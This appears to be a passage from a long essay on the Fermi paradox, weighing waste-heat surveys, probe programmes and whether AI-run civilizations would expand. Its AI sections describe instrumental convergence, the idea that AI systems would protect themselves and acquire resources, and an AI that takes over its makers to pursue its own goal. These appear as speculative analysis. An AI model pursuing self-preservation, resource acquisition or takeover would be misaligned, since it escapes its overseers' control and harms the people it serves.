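If one civilization could stop the others from expanding, there would be no need for nearly all of them to choose to stay home. Armstrong and Sandberg take this possibility seriously. An early civilization could place probes around the Galaxy with orders to prevent anyone else from building their own, so one set of instructions would replace thousands of separate decisions.

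Kipping is more doubtful and cites Duncan Forgan's work on two versions of the idea. Forgan argued that a shared policy across the whole Galaxy is hard to maintain when messages travel no faster than light. He also found that probes designed to hunt other probes generally do little to reduce their numbers. A civilization that placed its guards before any rival appeared might do better.

In either case, enforcers have to be close to the civilizations they police. Suppose an enforcer stays home and watches a star 50,000 light-years away. It sees a forbidden launch 50,000 years late, and its response takes at least another 50,000 years to arrive. By then, a probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has covered 1,000 light-years and passed many stars where it could have stopped to make copies. To prevent this, the enforcer must already have machines near every star that might produce a civilization,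 including ours. That could explain why the Galaxy looks empty, but it requires somebody to have sent a fleet across the Galaxy, which Lampton denies.

### What do searches for waste heat rule out?

Astronomers can look for some kinds of expansion. A civilization that surrounds stars with solar collectors (Dyson spheres) must release the energy as heat, and collectors near room temperature would glow in the infrared. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) argues that the grabby aliens hypothesis has the advantage that observations of other galaxies could in principle verify it.

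In the largest of the recent surveys, *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) use infrared measurements of 19,617 galaxies. They conclude with 95% confidence that at most one nearby galaxy in about 6,200 turns more than 21% of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat at about 300 K. If nearby galaxies typically held 1,000 old civilizations each, fewer than about one civilization in six million could have converted that much starlight.

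Curtis and colleagues object that this method only sets an upper limit on a galaxy's artificial heat. It doesn't separate that heat from the glow of dust, and it discards galaxies with very active centres or rapid star formation, which might include a real case of artificial heat. They model the stars, dust and central black hole of each galaxy separately. They find no sign of Dyson spheres in 129 galaxies and conclude that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have a quarter of their starlight enclosed. The small sample makes this a much weaker limit on how common such galaxies are, but the analysis of each galaxy is better. Their method can detect the use of 4 to 5% of the starlight in old, quiet galaxies, and about 20% in spirals like ours.

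An earlier search of about 5 million stars in our Galaxy identified a few possible Dyson spheres. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) examined two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the extra infrared light came from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars.

These results are evidence against civilizations that want all the computation they can get, at least if those civilizations fill a galaxy and then stop or spread slowly. The results are a poor test of fast expanders. A typical galaxy in the survey by Huang and colleagues is about 270 million light-years away. A civilization spreading from there at 90% of the speed of light would reach us only 30 million years after its first light did, so we would have to be looking during that short interval to see it.

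The surveys would also miss the societies that Lampton describes. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, who uses their method to study the Sun's surroundings. The astronomer would miss a complete Dyson sphere around the Sun, and could be confident of having found us only if we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years.

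## Would civilizations run by AI stay at home?

Lampton sets the technological singularity aside and uses human history as evidence of what an information-driven society would want. Other writers expect machines to replace biological intelligence early in a civilization's life. Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* suggests that human intelligence may be "just a brief phase before machines take over", which might explain why we have not seen any aliens. If so, whether an old civilization travels depends on what its AI wants, and human history, such as that of the tea trade, is weak evidence of what an AI would want.

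### Why almost any AI might want more resources

The best-known argument that AI would expand starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the thesis in 2012. Lane uses the same reasoning to argue that any alien civilization would seek self-preservation and resources, whatever its ultimate goals.

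Even an AI that wanted only knowledge would have a use for more matter and energy. If its one goal were to know whether a certain mathematical statement is true, more computers would help it find a proof and then check it for mistakes. Bostrom makes a similar point about a machine whose goal is to make a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it always has a reason to build better counting equipment.

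But a useful resource may not be worth fetching. If each independent check misses a mistake half the time, 40 checks leave less than a one in a trillion chance of missing it. An AI that cared even slightly about anything besides catching mistakes would probably stop there, though one with no other goal might carry on because it would have no other use for the resources. Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to expect an AI to want some resources, but how far it would go to get them depends on its goals.

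### Data centres in orbit

The AI industry's plans for orbital data centres show how large this demand for power and hardware could become. Ivliev reports that SpaceX's published plan is to add about a gigawatt of orbital computing a year by the end of 2027 and about a terawatt a year within several years. With 120 kilowatts of computing on each satellite, SpaceX would have to launch about 8,300 satellites a year at first and 8.3 million a year later. It has sought approval for a million satellites, which it would launch in about six weeks at the later rate.

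SpaceX envisions eventually using an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon to send satellites into deep space, adding 500 to 1,000 terawatts of computing a year. Google, Amazon and Blue Origin have also announced work on orbital computing. At a constant 1,000 terawatts a year, it would take about 380 billion years to build enough computers to use the Sun's whole output, so these plans give no reason to leave the Solar System unless the yearly rate keeps growing.

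### Turning inward

By contrast, John Smart's transcension hypothesis (2012), as Ivliev summarizes it, is that advanced civilizations move inward, towards dense and efficient computation, and lose interest in colonizing space.

The delays that might keep a society from spreading over many stars also matter inside a single computer. Light crosses a computer one metre wide in about 3 billionths of a second, but takes about 43 thousandths of a second to cross one as wide as the Earth. If an AI's parts must all work closely together, making it larger can slow it down, and computers around another star would be almost useless to it. An information-driven society run by such an AI would behave much as Lampton expects, even if it had no interest in observing distant planets.

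Ivliev replies that a civilization could do both, spending nearly all its resources on dense computers at home and a tiny share on probes. Transcension would then describe where most of the resources go. Smart makes a stronger claim in his title, that sufficiently advanced civilizations "invariably leave our universe". That claim is open to the objection that a few exceptions could fill the Galaxy. Ivliev's weaker version is easier to believe, but it doesn't explain the absence of probes.

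### Cooperation and diminishing returns

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) develops an argument he first posted in 2024, starting with hunter-gatherers. Large game is hard to catch. In the wet season, Hadza hunters in Tanzania succeeded on average once in 37 hunting days. A hunter who has just made a big kill gains little from eating the last of it, while a hungry neighbour gains a lot. If the two share, both are more likely to survive, so evolution favours cooperation. Vallstrom argues that AIs would face the same pressure if they met the conditions for evolution, and that they might have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies because extra resources would bring them less and less benefit.

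Vallstrom defines "diminishing returns" more strictly than economists usually do. The benefit from an amount *x* of resources must eventually grow more slowly than every root of *x* (the square root, the cube root and so on). The logarithm, ln *x*, meets this condition. Vallstrom cites research in which people's life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their income, and other work suggesting that rich countries gain very little well-being from using more material.

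Suppose, then, that the value of holding *x* stars is ln *x*. A second star adds 0.69 units of value, and the hundred-billionth adds only about a hundred-billionth of a unit, but all the stars from the second to the hundred-billionth together add about 25 units. A civilization with self-replicating probes has to supply the resources for only the first launch. Diminishing returns therefore keep a civilization at home only if reaching each additional star takes more resources than the star is worth.

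The argument from cooperation has a similar gap. A cooperative AI might refuse to conquer its neighbours, but an uninhabited star system has nobody to cooperate with or harm. Evolution may also favour expansion, since AIs that made more copies of themselves would become more numerous. Vallstrom rightly points out that colonization cannot grow exponentially for ever, because every colony takes up space. At a fixed top speed, the volume a civilization holds can grow no faster than the cube of time. That is still fast enough to fill the Galaxy, and Vallstrom appends an algorithm for colonizing a galaxy quickly.

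The evidence about people is also mixed. Vallstrom cites experiments in which wealthier people returned misdelivered money more often. But he also cites games in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money, and the share given away falls as the sum grows. In other experiments, people become less reluctant to lie when they have more to gain. These results are a risky basis for predicting the behaviour of machines a billion years old.

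### Would a rational AI give up the Galaxy?

In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergei Popov published an article in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* on AI rationality as an explanation of Fermi's paradox. According to Ivliev, Popov argues that civilizations will become too complex for their members to govern and will delegate more of their major decisions to AI. If the wish to expand across the Galaxy comes mainly from prestige, romance or other irrational motives, a rational AI would drop it.

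Rudolf Albrecht proposed a similar idea earlier, in a 1988 chapter that Ivliev also describes. He thought that the technologies needed to expand into space might change the reasons for doing so, and that people might become passengers in systems they had created. This is close to Lampton's transition, except that the motives change because machines take over the decisions.

Popov's mechanism could help with part of the universality problem. If one AI makes every major decision for a civilization, no dissident group can launch a probe on its own. But the AIs of different civilizations would still need to reach the same decision, and rationality alone doesn't ensure that, because two equally rational AIs with different goals may choose differently.

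In a reply published in June 2026, Ivliev argues that rationality depends on goals and that many ordinary goals would justify small, quiet probes. A civilization might want to store its knowledge and genomes somewhere safe, or to study a living planet up close. Neither requires settlers or an empire. Ivliev presents this as a rejection of Popov's conclusion, but their positions seem closer than that. As Ivliev summarizes it, Popov's claim is about expansion for irrational reasons, so it leaves room for a probe with a practical purpose.

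The dispute also affects the timing Lampton's argument needs. Ivliev thinks the decisive threshold comes when AI can run and extend industry beyond the home planet and launch probes to other stars. He guesses that humanity will reach it in roughly 50 to 200 years. If Lampton's transition takes several centuries, a civilization on Ivliev's schedule could launch its first probes before the transition was over.

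### What is a backup worth?

Ivliev states the case for backups as a condition:

*pV* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, *V* is the value the civilization puts on its survival and heritage, and *c* is the share of its energy budget that the probes would use. Ivliev says *c* is so small that a cautious civilization would favour some backups as long as *p* is nonzero and *V* is finite.

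This doesn't quite follow. A very small *p* multiplied by a finite *V* can still be less than *c*. The two sides are also in different units, since *V* is a value and *c* is a share of energy. And *p* is the whole risk, when what matters is how much of it a backup removes. A better condition is

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *V* > *C*,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of losing everything without and with the backup, over the same period, and *C* is the cost in the same units as *V*.

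Ivliev's programme sends one 10 kg probe to each of about 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years, over 10,000 years. Suppose launch losses and braking raise the energy needed a thousandfold, and the civilization replaces the whole fleet every 10,000 years. If the civilization uses 10¹⁶ watts, the lower of Ivliev's figures for a planet-wide civilization, the fleet takes about one part in seven million of its energy. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe over the next billion years is 10%, and that a catastrophe would destroy the value of everything the civilization could otherwise do with its energy in that time. The fleet would then be worth its energy if it saved the civilization from only about one catastrophe in a few hundred thousand.

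Considering energy alone, Ivliev's conclusion still holds after the correction. But the probes themselves might be dangerous. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that self-replicating probes could spread through the Galaxy like an infection. If the fleet had a one in a thousand chance of destroying its makers over the same billion years, it would have to save them from 1% of catastrophes to offset that risk. Limits on copying and the shutdown controls that Ivliev expects would reduce the danger without removing it.

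It is also unclear which catastrophes a distant backup would help with. A base elsewhere in the home system is enough protection against an asteroid. Probes around other stars help if the home star becomes dangerous, but if the AI running the civilization is faulty, its copies may have the same fault. Ivliev lists AI failure as one reason to make backups, but backups may reduce that risk less than most others.

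Needing backups wouldn't naturally lead a civilization to fill the Galaxy either. If each backup has an independent 50% chance of surviving, ten of them give a 99.9% chance that at least one does. Ivliev's 10,000 systems are only a ten-millionth of the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars. Ivliev allows each probe to produce two or three more, which gives a million to a billion sites within a few million years, but even a billion is 1% of the stars. One old civilization could carry out the whole programme without ever sending anything to the Solar System.

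### Could AI end civilizations first?

Few civilizations may survive long enough to choose whether to stay at home. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) discusses a proposal by Michael Garrett, of the University of Manchester, that advanced AI is a "great filter" limiting how long technological civilizations last. Ivliev adds that, in Garrett's account, the filter takes effect before they are securely established on more than one planet.

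An AI capable of destroying its makers might also be capable of expanding without them. In a comment on Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), the user turchin objects that an AI might build self-replicating probes before it failed. Garrett's filter therefore works best if the disaster comes early and leaves nothing behind that can launch a probe. A war fought with AI weapons might do that. An AI that took over to pursue some goal of its own would be more likely to survive, and it would have a reason to gather resources because of instrumental convergence.

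### What can we infer about AI from the silence?

The empty sky is stronger evidence that AI doesn't expand if we expected many civilizations to begin with than if we expected few.

Suppose there are even odds that civilizations are common or rare, and even odds that AI nearly always expands or never does. If the two questions are independent, there are four equally likely cases. Suppose also that silence is impossible only when civilizations are common and their AI expands. Seeing silence eliminates that case. AI expands in only one of the remaining three, so the probability that it expands falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

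If we already thought that civilizations were probably rare, the silence is much less informative. With a 90% prior probability that they are rare, the probability that AI expands falls only to

0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47.

The simpler explanation for most of the silence is then that there is hardly anyone to build an AI. Anyone persuaded by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord that we may well be alone should therefore infer very little about AI from the silence. The case in which AI "never expands" also includes Garrett's scenario, in which it destroys everyone, so a lower probability of expansion isn't necessarily good news.

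There is a further reason for caution. Observers like us may arise only in places that no expansion has reached. If so, people who look at the sky will tend to find it empty even in a universe where civilizations are common and AI expands. Let *s* be the chance that such people see silence in that case. With even odds on both questions, the probability that AI expands, given silence, is

(1 + *s*) / (3 + *s*).

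When *s* is 0, this is 1/3, as in the first example. When *s* is 0.9, it is about 0.49, and when *s* is 1, silence makes no difference. In the grabby aliens model, where expansion is fast, *s* is high.

Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption would add a correction, because expansion reduces the number of observers. Suppose there are 1,000 times as many observers when civilizations are common, but expansion prevents half of them from arising. If we weight each case by its number of observers, the probability that AI expands returns to about a third, even when *s* is 1. But that reduction comes from our own existence and doesn't depend on any observations of the sky.

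This selection effect would not apply to the quiet probes that Ivliev imagines. Ivliev correctly notes that Hanson and colleagues assume expansion is visible, but their model also requires expanding civilizations to keep others from arising. Probes that leave living planets alone would not do that, so observers could evolve with one nearby, and *s* would depend on how well we had searched. Ivliev suggests looking on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits, and says such searches remain underdeveloped.

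If every system had a probe, a search that could find nine in ten probes would reduce *s* to 0.1. Finding nothing would then lower the probability that AI expands to about 0.35. But if 1,000 civilizations had each sent probes only to the nearest 10,000 systems, the chance that any had reached ours would be about one in 10,000. Even a perfect search that found nothing would then leave the probability that AI expands at almost exactly one half.
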